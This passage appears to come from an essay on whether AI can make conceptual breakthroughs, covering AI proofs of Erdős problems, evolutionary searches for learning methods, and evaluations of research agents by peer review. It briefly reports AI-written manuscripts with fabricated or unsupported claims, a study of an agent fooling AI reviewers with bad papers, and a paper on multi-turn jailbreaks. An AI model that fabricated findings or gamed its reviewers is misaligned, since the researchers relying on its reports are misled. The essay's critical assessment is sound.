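Bradley accepts that machines can produce good ideas, but argues that the search space is so large that they produce far more bad ones. LeCun traces the problem back to the 1950s, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. They thought a computer could solve any problem by searching, as long as it could check each proposed solution. But for most interesting problems, the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

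Brute-force search quickly becomes impractical as the number of design choices grows. Suppose a training method involves 10 design choices with four options each. That gives 4^10 combinations, or about a million. If each test takes five minutes and a laboratory can run 10,000 tests at once, it can try every combination in under nine hours. With 20 choices, there are about a trillion combinations, and the same laboratory would need more than a thousand years.

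If a researcher can rule out two of the four options for every choice without ever discarding the best one, the trillion combinations shrink to a million and the search again takes nine hours. Fairly modest judgement about each of the 20 choices therefore makes the search a million times shorter.

Experiments can replace some of this judgement, because the laboratory doesn't have to try every combination. If each choice affects the result independently, it can settle the choices one at a time with about 80 tests. Researchers can find many small improvements in roughly this way. The approach fails when several changes help only in combination. For example, removing recurrence alone from a 2014 translation system would have made it much worse, because the system would have lost information about word order, so a search that kept only improvements would have rejected the change.

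The other limit is the cost of a reliable test. If one idea in 1,000 works, a laboratory has to try about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. That would cost $30,000 at $10 a test, but $3 billion at $1 million a test. The natural solution is to run a cheap test first. Suppose the cheap test passes every good idea but also 1% of the bad ones. From 3,000 ideas it would pass about 3 good ones and 30 bad ones, and testing those 33 at full scale would cost $33 million.

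So experiments can largely replace taste in choosing ideas, provided that small tests predict the results of large ones, which they sometimes fail to do. The transformer's advantage seems to have grown with scale, so a small test might have ranked it below several tricks that stop helping in larger models. The selection argument is therefore strongest for ideas whose value appears only in large, expensive experiments, and weak for ideas that a small experiment can confirm. It would also weaken if models became better at judging which ideas are promising.

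### Open problems as a test

Mathematics can be used to test the interpolation argument, because a computer can verify a proof and a truly open problem has no published answer to copy. But it is easy to mistake a solved problem for an open one. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, had missed.

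Bloom later helped Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI design a better test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from the 652 problems still open on his site. He picked those he considered the most interesting and difficult, and included only conjectures whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had no human help or internet access, only mathematical software and an offline library of papers up to 2022.

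A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, resolved two of the 68. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

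Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it resolved three more conjectures.

| Problem | What it asks | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small a set's largest number can be if all its subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Whether a nearly two-colourable infinite graph can need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
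| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Whether a graph with enough edges must contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Which growth rates are possible for graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Extra search helped with some problems but not others. Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. If every attempt on every problem had a 3% chance of success, the chance of solving problem 74 six times out of six would be less than one in a billion. So Astra could solve a few problems reliably and some occasionally, but it couldn't solve most of them at any budget the researchers tried.

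The repeated successes also count against the comparison with a monkey at a typewriter. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also used three. This is hard to explain as luck or as recall of a single memorised solution.

Progress since then has been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, with or without AI, as of 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

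### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This suggests most of them did not come from enormous searches, though an average over published results may leave out the computation spent on failed attempts.

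The claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. At the time of the release, mathematicians had not confirmed either proof. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted said the release contained solutions to hundreds of open questions, but did not endorse the findings.

Much of the collection still lacks full verification. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published in late November, reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results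 to be correct or fixable, but also expects some serious errors among the proofs without Lean versions.

Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about ten earlier OpenAI results.

### New concepts or old techniques?

Even a correct solution to a famous problem may contain no new concept. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a problem can stay unsolved for decades only because everyone has missed a small change to a known method. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Bloom names three exceptions, each famous in its field, and calls their solution a "watershed moment".

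One was the unit-distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Quanta Magazine describes an AI proof, apparently this one, that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. In Boden's terms this looks like a combination of existing ideas, but it changed what other mathematicians did next, which is a large part of what we mean by a conceptual breakthrough. It also partly meets Wolf's demand for new connections between fields.

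Two of Astra's results count against the idea that models only agree with experts. Erdős had conjectured the opposite of Astra's result on problem 1, and he and two colleagues had suspected the opposite of its result on problem 74. But the model was told that it could either prove or disprove each statement, so disagreement was one of two permitted answers. Wolf wants systems that question an assumption nobody has asked them about. The October release gives a hint of this. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

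Bloom's work on problem 1 gives LeCun's view some support. Astra found the answer with an argument that builds a sequence of matrices with special properties. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, regular grids of points, and he found this a more natural way to represent it.

Other solutions may be hard for people to use. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. If the paper contains a new concept, somebody will have to extract it before it can influence the field.

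Models can now reach important mathematical results that were not in their training data, sometimes in several ways. This makes it very hard to maintain the simple argument that they only interpolate from that data. There is much less evidence that they form new concepts. Bloom's summaries of problems 1 and 74 describe clever arrangements of familiar tools, though he stresses that mathematicians have only begun to understand the solutions.

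### How much carries over to machine learning

The ability to find combinations of known techniques that specialists have missed should carry over to machine learning, since much of deep learning came from such combinations. It should help most in the mathematical parts of the field, as Bradley expected.

Results are harder to verify in machine learning than in mathematics. Lean can check definitively whether a proof is correct, and a correct proof stays valid however large the problem gets. An experiment with a small network gives a noisy result that may not hold for a large one. Problem 74 cost at most $271 per solution, including the Lean proof, while a convincing test of a new architecture may need many large training runs. But partial progress is easier to measure in machine learning. A half-finished proof scored nothing on Epoch AI's test, but if a new training method lowers the loss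 by 1%, an agent can see that it may be on the right track.

The biggest difference is who supplies the question. Bloom gave the models precise statements that mathematicians had already identified as important. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that finding the right statement to prove is often much harder for him than proving it. With the transformer, Uszkoreit himself had to suspect that translation was possible without recurrence, because nobody had given its inventors that conjecture.

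## Learning methods found by automated search

People who use a program to search for learning methods define what counts as a candidate and how to score one, and the program looks for candidates that score well. Mathematicians do much the same when they give a model an open problem, because they state precisely what would solve it.

An automated search for learning methods has four parts. The search space is the set of candidates the program can express, such as every network built from ten kinds of layer. A variation rule turns existing candidates into new ones. A score ranks the candidates, usually after a short training run on a small task. The budget limits how many candidates the computer can test.

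Many of these systems use evolution to vary their candidates. The program keeps a population of, say, 1,000 candidates. It draws ten at random, copies the best one, randomly changes the copy, adds it to the population and deletes the oldest member. Useful changes accumulate over many rounds, which gives evolution a large advantage over random guessing when good candidates are rare.

People usually choose all four parts before the search starts, so a good result may depend heavily on their choices. To judge how the result bears on Premise 2, we have to separate what the program searched from what people had fixed.

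### Neural architecture search

Early systems of this kind searched only for architectures. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose designs for other networks, and rewarded it according to how accurate each design was. The search ran on 800 GPUs. Its best design for classifying small photographs had an error rate 0.09 percentage points lower than the best earlier network of a similar kind.

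*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang et al., 2020) points out that such searches typically built their candidates from expert-designed layers, and that every candidate learned by backpropagation. Within two years, better search spaces reduced the hardware needed for comparable experiments from hundreds of GPUs to one. But these spaces held so many good designs that sophisticated search methods often barely beat random choice, which suggests that much of the insight went into designing the space.

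Zoph and Le also searched for a better recurrent network for language modelling, a year before the transformer was published, and found one that beat the LSTM. Every candidate was recurrent, so the search could not have found the transformer with any amount of compute.

### AutoML-Zero

Real and colleagues, also at Google, tried to remove as much human design as possible. In AutoML-Zero, each candidate is a complete learning algorithm, written as a short program with three functions. Setup sets the starting values, Predict turns an input into an answer, and Learn runs after each training example, once the correct answer is available.

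The building blocks are 65 operations from school mathematics, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Real and colleagues left out derivatives and all concepts from machine learning. The search can therefore produce gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, only by combining these simpler operations.

Good programs are rare in this space. Even for fitting a simple linear relationship, only about one random program in 10 million did better than the standard method. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search on that task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

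#### A found program, step by step

In one experiment, two-layer neural networks with random weights, called "teachers", generated the training data. With a single teacher, the evolutionary search hard-coded that teacher's weights into the program. When the search used many teachers, one program had to work for all of them, so it had to learn the weights.

The table shows the program that evolution found, in simpler notation. The numbers are invented. The network has two inner units, the input *x* is 2, and the correct answer *y* is 3.

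| Function | Instruction | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Choose first-layer weights *W*, second-layer weights *v* and a learning rate *r* | *W* = (1, −1), *v* = (1, 3), *r* = 0.1 |
| Predict | *h* = *W* × *x* | (2, −2) |
| | *a* = max(0, *h*) | (2, 0) |
| | *p* = sum of *v* × *a* | 2 |
| Learn | *s* = 1 where *h* is positive, otherwise 0 | (1, 0) |
| | *e* = *y* − *p* | 1 |
| | *k* = *r* × *e* | 0.1 |
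| | *d* = *k* × *s* | (0.1, 0) |
| | *q* = *d* × *v* | (0.1, 0) |
| | Add *q* × *x* to *W* | *W* = (1.2, −1) |
| | Add *d* to *v* | *v* = (1.1, 3) |

With the new weights, the prediction rises from 2 to 2.64, closer to the correct answer of 3. The line that computes *q* is the backpropagation step. It carries the error back through the second-layer weights, so that each first-layer weight changes in proportion to its effect on the answer.

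The program also uses an approximate weight update. The exact change to the active unit's second-layer weight would be *k* × *a*, or 0.2, because a more active unit has more influence on the answer. The program adds only 0.1, because *d* records whether a unit was active but not how active it was. This makes Learn one instruction shorter, and the network still learns.

#### How much the design had made reachable

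For this experiment, Real and colleagues had cut the list of operations to the 14 that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent needs. Predict had three instructions, each chosen from three operations, which allows 27 sequences of operations, not counting the choice of which stored values each operation uses. Learn had nine instructions, each chosen from eight operations, which allows about 134 million sequences. One of those eight operations was the step function that computes *s*, which is also the derivative of max(0, *x*). With these teachers, a two-layer network was guaranteed to fit the data.

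The search therefore rediscovered a known method that its design had put within reach. It is also doubtful that the resulting program amounts to the concept of backpropagation, which is a general procedure for any number of layers. The program covers only a two-layer case, and its language has no loops or function calls, so a deeper network would have needed separate code for every layer. Real and colleagues recognised the general method in it because they already knew that method.

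A second experiment was much less restricted. Evolution started from empty programs, could use 58 operations in both Predict and Learn, and could vary the length of each function up to a limit. Candidates had to distinguish between pairs of object types in tiny images. The search used 10,000 processor cores, and runs generally lasted five days. On the original full-size images, the best program reached 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network that people had designed and tuned with equal resources.

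That program added random noise *u* to its input *x* in one place, subtracted it in another, and multiplied the two versions together through a table of weights:

score = (*x* + *u*)ᵀ *W* (*x* − *u*)

The program computed the gradient correctly and then scaled it to a fixed length. It also summed the weights from all training steps and used the total when answering test questions. The language had no command for telling training from testing, but the scoring procedure alternated between Predict and Learn during training and ran only Predict during testing. The program copied the total into its working weights at the end of Predict and restored the ordinary weights at the start of Learn, so the total stayed in place only during testing.

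Researchers already knew versions of all these techniques, but the list of operations did not include them. In Boden's terms, they were new to the system but not to history. One result has no obvious precedent. When the task had ten types of object instead of two, 24 of 30 runs calculated the learning rate from the average of the weights, and none of 30 control runs did. Real and colleagues could not explain why. The search could not have found some other techniques however long it ran. For instance, the programs processed one example at a time, so they could not implement batch normalisation.

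### Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched only for an optimizer. They fixed the network, the calculation of gradients and the training loop, and let programs combine 45 mathematical functions. The evolutionary search started from AdamW, the standard optimizer. This starting point mattered, because the best of more than two million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

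AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. The new optimizer, Lion, keeps only one, *m*. With *g* as the latest gradient, it computes

step = sign(0.9 × *m* + 0.1 × *g*)

new *m* = 0.99 × *m* + 0.01 × *g*

The sign function turns any positive number into 1 and any negative number into −1, so every parameter moves by the same amount, apart from a small adjustment that shrinks large weights. Lion also needs less memory because it stores one average instead of two.

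The whole search took about 3,000 days of computing time on Google's TPU V2 chips. Each test lasted at most 20 minutes on one chip, but the programs were meant for tasks that could be more than 10,000 times larger. Chen and colleagues found that programs could keep improving on the small tests while getting worse on tests about 500 times larger. They therefore retested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger, and dropped any that failed to beat the baseline.

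The raw program still contained a lot of unnecessary code, so software removed the instructions that had no effect. Chen and colleagues then removed three more functions by hand and recognized that dividing a number by its absolute value is the same as taking its sign. They also merged two averaging steps, with factors of about 0.9 and 1.1, into a single step with a factor of 0.99, the product of the two.

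The optimizer Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to 2 percentage points and needed up to five times less computation in one stage of training. Google has used it in a system that predicts clicks on advertisements. The gain was smaller for language models. Models with up to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on text from a collection of 1.6 trillion tokens, reached the same loss with Lion as with an established optimizer, although the models trained with Lion did slightly better on test questions. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) adds that Lion's abrupt sign function can keep some models from settling on a solution.

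Optimizers that use the sign had existed since at least 1993. The new part was using one average to take a step and a different one to update the memory. Chen and colleagues note that earlier searches could not have found this, because people had fixed how the optimizer keeps its running average. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that another evolutionary search arrived at sign-based steps. This looks like a machine version of Merton's multiples, though that search tested its candidates on training runs of only 500 steps.

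### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning relies on a value function, which predicts how much reward the system will collect from its current situation onwards. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a search could replace such a basic concept. Their search found an alternative to the value function and a way to learn it. The search used only toy environments, but the learning rule it produced also worked to some extent on Atari video games.

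Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) scaled this approach up in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. A separate network, the meta-network, holds the learning rule in its parameters. Agents play games and learn by the current rule, and the search adjusts the meta-network based on their performance. The agents also make predictions whose meaning the search has to discover. Some turned out to indicate upcoming large rewards or how undecided the agent would soon be about its actions.

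*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the rule beat earlier hand-designed rules on Atari and worked on sets of games it had not been trained on. A version that learned from a wider range of games performed even better.

Of these results, the new predictions come closest to a new concept, because they fill part of the role that researchers had given the value function. But they exist only as numbers in a trained network. Real and colleagues note that a method written as an equation or program can be easier to interpret and reuse. Other researchers can run the new rule as it is, but to build on its ideas they will have to work out what the predictions mean, much as Bloom had to restate Astra's argument in terms of lattices.

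### Language models as a source of changes

Random changes to a program usually break it, so newer systems use a language model to propose changes. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) traces this approach to FunSearch, in which a language model altered short programs inside an evolutionary search. FunSearch found programs that packed items into bins better than classical rules did. AlphaEvolve, which produced the record for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices, applies the same approach on a larger scale.

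AlphaEvolve has also produced learning methods. According to *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind used it to improve algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. A standard method repeatedly shifts a player towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds, and some versions give old rounds less weight. AlphaEvolve's variant adjusts this weight based on how volatile the results are, and it beat the leading alternatives.

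A language model trained on descriptions of the standard methods may reproduce them. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) therefore excluded the usual mechanisms of reinforcement learning from its search. The search still found rules that were competitive on several benchmark tasks after a separate round of tuning their settings. *EvoX* (2026) describes a system that also searches for a better strategy for choosing and varying candidates, which people normally fix in advance. In one comparison, a fixed strategy stopped making progress while the evolving one kept producing sudden improvements.

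### ASI-Arch and its successors

ASI-Arch uses language models to propose architectures, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. The paper about it was originally titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites it under that title. The current version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), still presents the system as a move from automated optimisation to automated innovation.

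The system worked on linear attention. In an ordinary transformer, the number of comparisons between words grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention avoids this by summarising earlier words in a fixed-size memory. DeltaNet, the starting design, checks what its memory already predicts for the current word and stores only a correction.

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 in larger models, counted 105 as state of the art, and then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best design averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, against 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

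The gain is real but small, and most of it came from the eight tests that had guided the search. The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those tests but by only 0.25 on six new ones. One of the five finalists was worse than Mamba2 overall.

Xu and colleagues also stress that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, and they conclude that breakthroughs grow steadily with computation. But they counted designs that passed a fixed standard, so if a constant share of designs passes, the total rises in a straight line even when the best design never improves.

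All five finalists used several parallel paths through the network, controlled by adjustable gates or routers. Gates and routers are familiar parts, and ASI-Arch could consult about 150 notes drawn from 100 papers by human researchers. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the origin of each design idea, and it attributed 51.7% of the ideas to that literature.

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms. Its architecture results have the same totals as ASI-Arch's, 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so they don't look like independent confirmation.

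A search from October 2026 produced a more distinctive idea with far fewer tests. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a design called Context-First DeltaNet, which adds a second, simpler memory that contributes the same information to every query. The simple memory learns first, and the main memory then learns to correct the remaining error. For example, if the correct value is 10 and the two memories together predict 6, the simple memory might reduce the error from 4 to 3 before the main memory learns. The search evaluated 63 candidates, and the chosen design still beat three related ones in models of about 1.3 billion parameters. Fitting one part first and then fitting another to the remainder is an old technique in statistics, but its use here appears to be new.

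### What the machines found and what people fixed

| System | Building blocks people supplied | Objective and tests people chose | What the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural architecture search | Expert-designed layers; backpropagation | Accuracy on a standard dataset | Better arrangements of the layers |
| AutoML-Zero | School mathematics; three empty functions | Accuracy on small tasks | Backpropagation for two layers; other known techniques |
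| Lion | 45 functions; AdamW as the starting point | Results of short training runs | Sign-based steps with two different averaging factors |
| Learned reinforcement-learning rule (2025) | The form of the meta-network and agents | Reward in video games | Useful predictions with new meanings |
| AlphaEvolve on games | A language model and known algorithms | Performance in games with hidden information | Weighting that responds to volatility |
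| ASI-Arch | DeltaNet; notes from 100 papers | Loss, benchmarks and a language model's rating | New arrangements of paths and gates |
| Context-First DeltaNet | Existing designs for linear attention | A combined score on small models | A second memory that learns first |

These results include methods that apparently nobody had proposed before, such as Lion's pair of averaging factors and the predictions in the 2025 reinforcement-learning rule. Some of the results beat strong human designs. A search with only 63 candidates is hard to call brute force. A fixed objective doesn't rule out a breakthrough, since the transformer's inventors were also trying to improve the score on a standard translation test.

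Still, none of these methods has changed the direction of the field. Lion is another optimizer in the usual training loop, and ASI-Arch's designs are further variants of linear attention. Their limited influence so far is only weak evidence against the latest results, because the reinforcement-learning rule dates from 2025 and diffusion models took five years to catch on. It is stronger evidence against architecture search, which has had ten years.

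A new direction often requires dropping an assumption, but people had built the main assumptions into the search spaces of older methods. Language models that write code largely remove this obstacle, but they may not use the freedom. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let agents write any code for six machine-learning tasks, and 96.8% of the resulting methods still fell within design spaces based on human methods.

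The score can be just as restrictive. ASI-Arch stopped any run that trained at less than half the baseline's speed, and it made its first selection among models with 20 million parameters. A very different architecture might fail both tests, because its first implementation could be slow and an advantage like the transformer's may not show in small models.

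## Research agents on open-ended problems

A search program needs a score, and most research questions don't have one. A researcher who wants to know whether editing a language model's parameters can control its personality has to decide what would count as an answer, and may have to rethink the plan when the first experiments fail. Studies of agents on questions like this rely on people or other AI models to judge the work. How much we can learn from these studies depends on who the judges were and what material they had.

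### Ideas on paper and ideas put to the test

Judging an idea takes the least work when nobody has to try it first. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford took this approach in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 experts in natural language processing to write one research proposal each, and had a language model write proposals on the same seven topics. A model also rewrote all the proposals in one style to keep the writing from revealing who wrote them. The 79 expert reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the experts' ideas, but rated the model's ideas slightly lower for feasibility.

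The experts' ideas were probably not their best, since most of them came up with an idea just for the study and considered it about average for their own work. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on each topic were distinct.

An idea that sounds original as a proposal may not produce good research. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 experts to carry out ideas from the first study. Each expert received a human or machine idea at random, spent over 100 hours on it and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the machine's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones, and the machine's advantage disappeared. Its novelty scores fell too, even though a disappointing experiment doesn't make an idea less new. Perhaps the first reviewers were partly judging how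 novel the proposals sounded.

In a much larger study, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas in different fields with five agent systems and five language models. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same area and stayed much closer to the agents' starting papers than later human work did. They also matched future human research less well, but this doesn't suggest originality, since most of them stayed near those starting papers. This fits with Si's results, because a reviewer who sees one proposal at a time can't tell that the model has written it 20 times.

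### What peer review can measure

Finished papers give judges more evidence. In blind peer review, a conference sends each paper to a few researchers who don't know who wrote it, and accepts the papers with the best reviews. This test is very noisy, but it seems a natural one for machines because it is the usual test for human research.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, measured the noise in its peer review in 2014 and 2021 by giving the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted.

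The two figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 25, then the first committee accepts 12 or 13 papers that the second rejects, which is half of its acceptances. Two committees that picked papers at random would agree on about 6 acceptances instead of 12 or 13. Reviewers can therefore recognise quality to some extent, but a single acceptance is weak evidence of it.

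Peer review has since come under more strain. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026). Conferences now rely on software to match papers with reviewers, and many reviewers are inexperienced or work in a different area from the paper's. Even a well-matched reviewer isn't expected to check every line of a paper.

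AI reviewers could relieve the shortage. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026) describes a test by Gary King and Steven Worthington, who run a paid review service at Harvard. They had a Claude model review 124 papers for which they had 134 human reviews. A GPT model preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors, who ranked ten of the pairs, preferred it 87% of the time. The study has not been peer reviewed, and ten pairs is a small sample.

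King and Worthington also warn that AI favours conventional ideas, and that AI reviews may push science in the same direction. This would be a serious flaw in a test for conceptual breakthroughs. An AI reviewer can check methods and figures thoroughly and still mark a paper down for dropping an assumption that everyone else accepts. Human reviewers have the same weakness to some degree, and at least one reviewer of the transformer paper was lukewarm. Neither AI nor human reviewers can establish that an idea will change what a field works on, since that usually takes years to become clear.

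### Papers written by agents

The AI Scientist, made by the Japanese company Sakana AI, is the best-known system for producing whole papers. It generates an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes up the results. The second version no longer needs human-written starting code. In 2025 Sakana submitted three of the system's papers for double-blind review at a workshop of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. *Nature* published an account of the system in 2026.

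The achievement is less impressive because people filtered the system's output before submitting the three papers, and because workshops have a lower bar than the main conference. None of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

Filtering matters because a machine can easily write another paper. If each paper from a system has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits three has about an even chance of at least one acceptance, and one who submits ten has an 89% chance. If the developer announces the acceptance but not the rejections, nobody else can tell whether the system is good or just produced many papers. This is one of Kirgis and colleagues' main objections to using blind review as a test.

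Other companies have reported acceptances too. The Autoscience Institute's system Carl had three of four papers accepted for a conference in April 2025, with varying amounts of human input, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). Another company, Intology, said that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The paper described a way to get language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. So at least one paper written largely by a machine has apparently passed review at a major conference, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

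Papers written by AI systems tend to look worse on closer inspection. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which 10 of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed an automated review. Human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims among those 10. At Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference for papers with an AI as lead author, AI reviewers passed 80 of 315 submissions, and people helped choose the final 48. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*, one of the three prize-winning papers investigated whether an agent could fool AI reviewers with bad papers.

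*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports every run of a system that both chooses a research question and investigates it, so failed runs are not hidden. The system takes a recent technology, looks for problems in other fields, discards candidates with known weaknesses and has a different model criticise the rest. All five runs produced a complete paper whose results another program could recompute, with no human input on the research. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop level.

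Still, a person wrote the one or two sentences that set the research area. Over 13 development runs, changes to those sentences coincided with large shifts in the topics of the questions and papers. The final reviewers were also AI models that read only the papers, so their verdict has the limits that King and Worthington describe.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues think neither of the usual tests can show whether agents do open-ended research. Benchmarks with a fixed score leave out the decisions that make research open-ended, such as which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle the question, and when to give up and start again. Blind review allows open-ended work, but acceptance depends too much on chance, and a reviewer with only a few hours may not notice that a finding is wrong or already known. They would keep both tests and add a third, which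 they call a shadow evaluation.

In a shadow evaluation, an agent tries to answer the central question of a good paper without seeing the paper. The paper is not yet public, so the agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training. The paper's authors then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. They have spent months on the same question, so a plausible summary is unlikely to impress them.

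#### The two questions

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personalities of language models. Developers can make a model more cautious or more verbose by changing the numbers it computes while running, but this method has flaws. The agent had to find a way to adjust such traits by changing the model's parameters instead, and show whether the new method could adjust them independently. The agent also had to test whether changing the personality affected a behaviour it hadn't trained for.

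The other question was about models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. A hospital, for instance, might give the model the records of past patients with known diagnoses and use it to diagnose new ones. If the new patients differ from the old ones, the model may become less accurate without any visible sign. The agent had to design an alarm for this that used some feature specific to this kind of model. The alarm couldn't rely on the correct diagnoses, which often arrive much later, and it couldn't go off for harmless changes such as a switch from centimetres to inches.

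Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 using OpenClaw, software that lets a model work for days, use tools and delegate tasks to helper agents. It had $3,000 to spend on running the model, a separate allowance for GPUs and full internet access. It could also send drafts to four AI reviewers, one of them a helper agent that saw only the finished paper. The original deadline was five days, and Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth after the agents reported what they would do with more time. Apart from that, they fixed a software fault and asked for a more readable draft.

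#### What the reviewers found

The original authors rejected both papers. Their marks were:

| Criterion | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The traits looked hand-picked, and one of the measures might have been circular.

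The alarm paper claimed that nothing inside a model like TabPFN could help detect a harmful change. The agent had inferred this from a few signals that hadn't worked, an inference that the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Nguyen gave the agent some credit for a simpler alarm that used only the model's predictions and beat two established methods on artificial data. This alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agent hadn't compared it with the established methods on real changes.

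The personality paper scored highest on originality, and originality was not the lowest score for either paper. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The personality agent's reviewer was also interested in its finding that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave much more widely, although training on the harmful answers themselves can.

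#### The five failures

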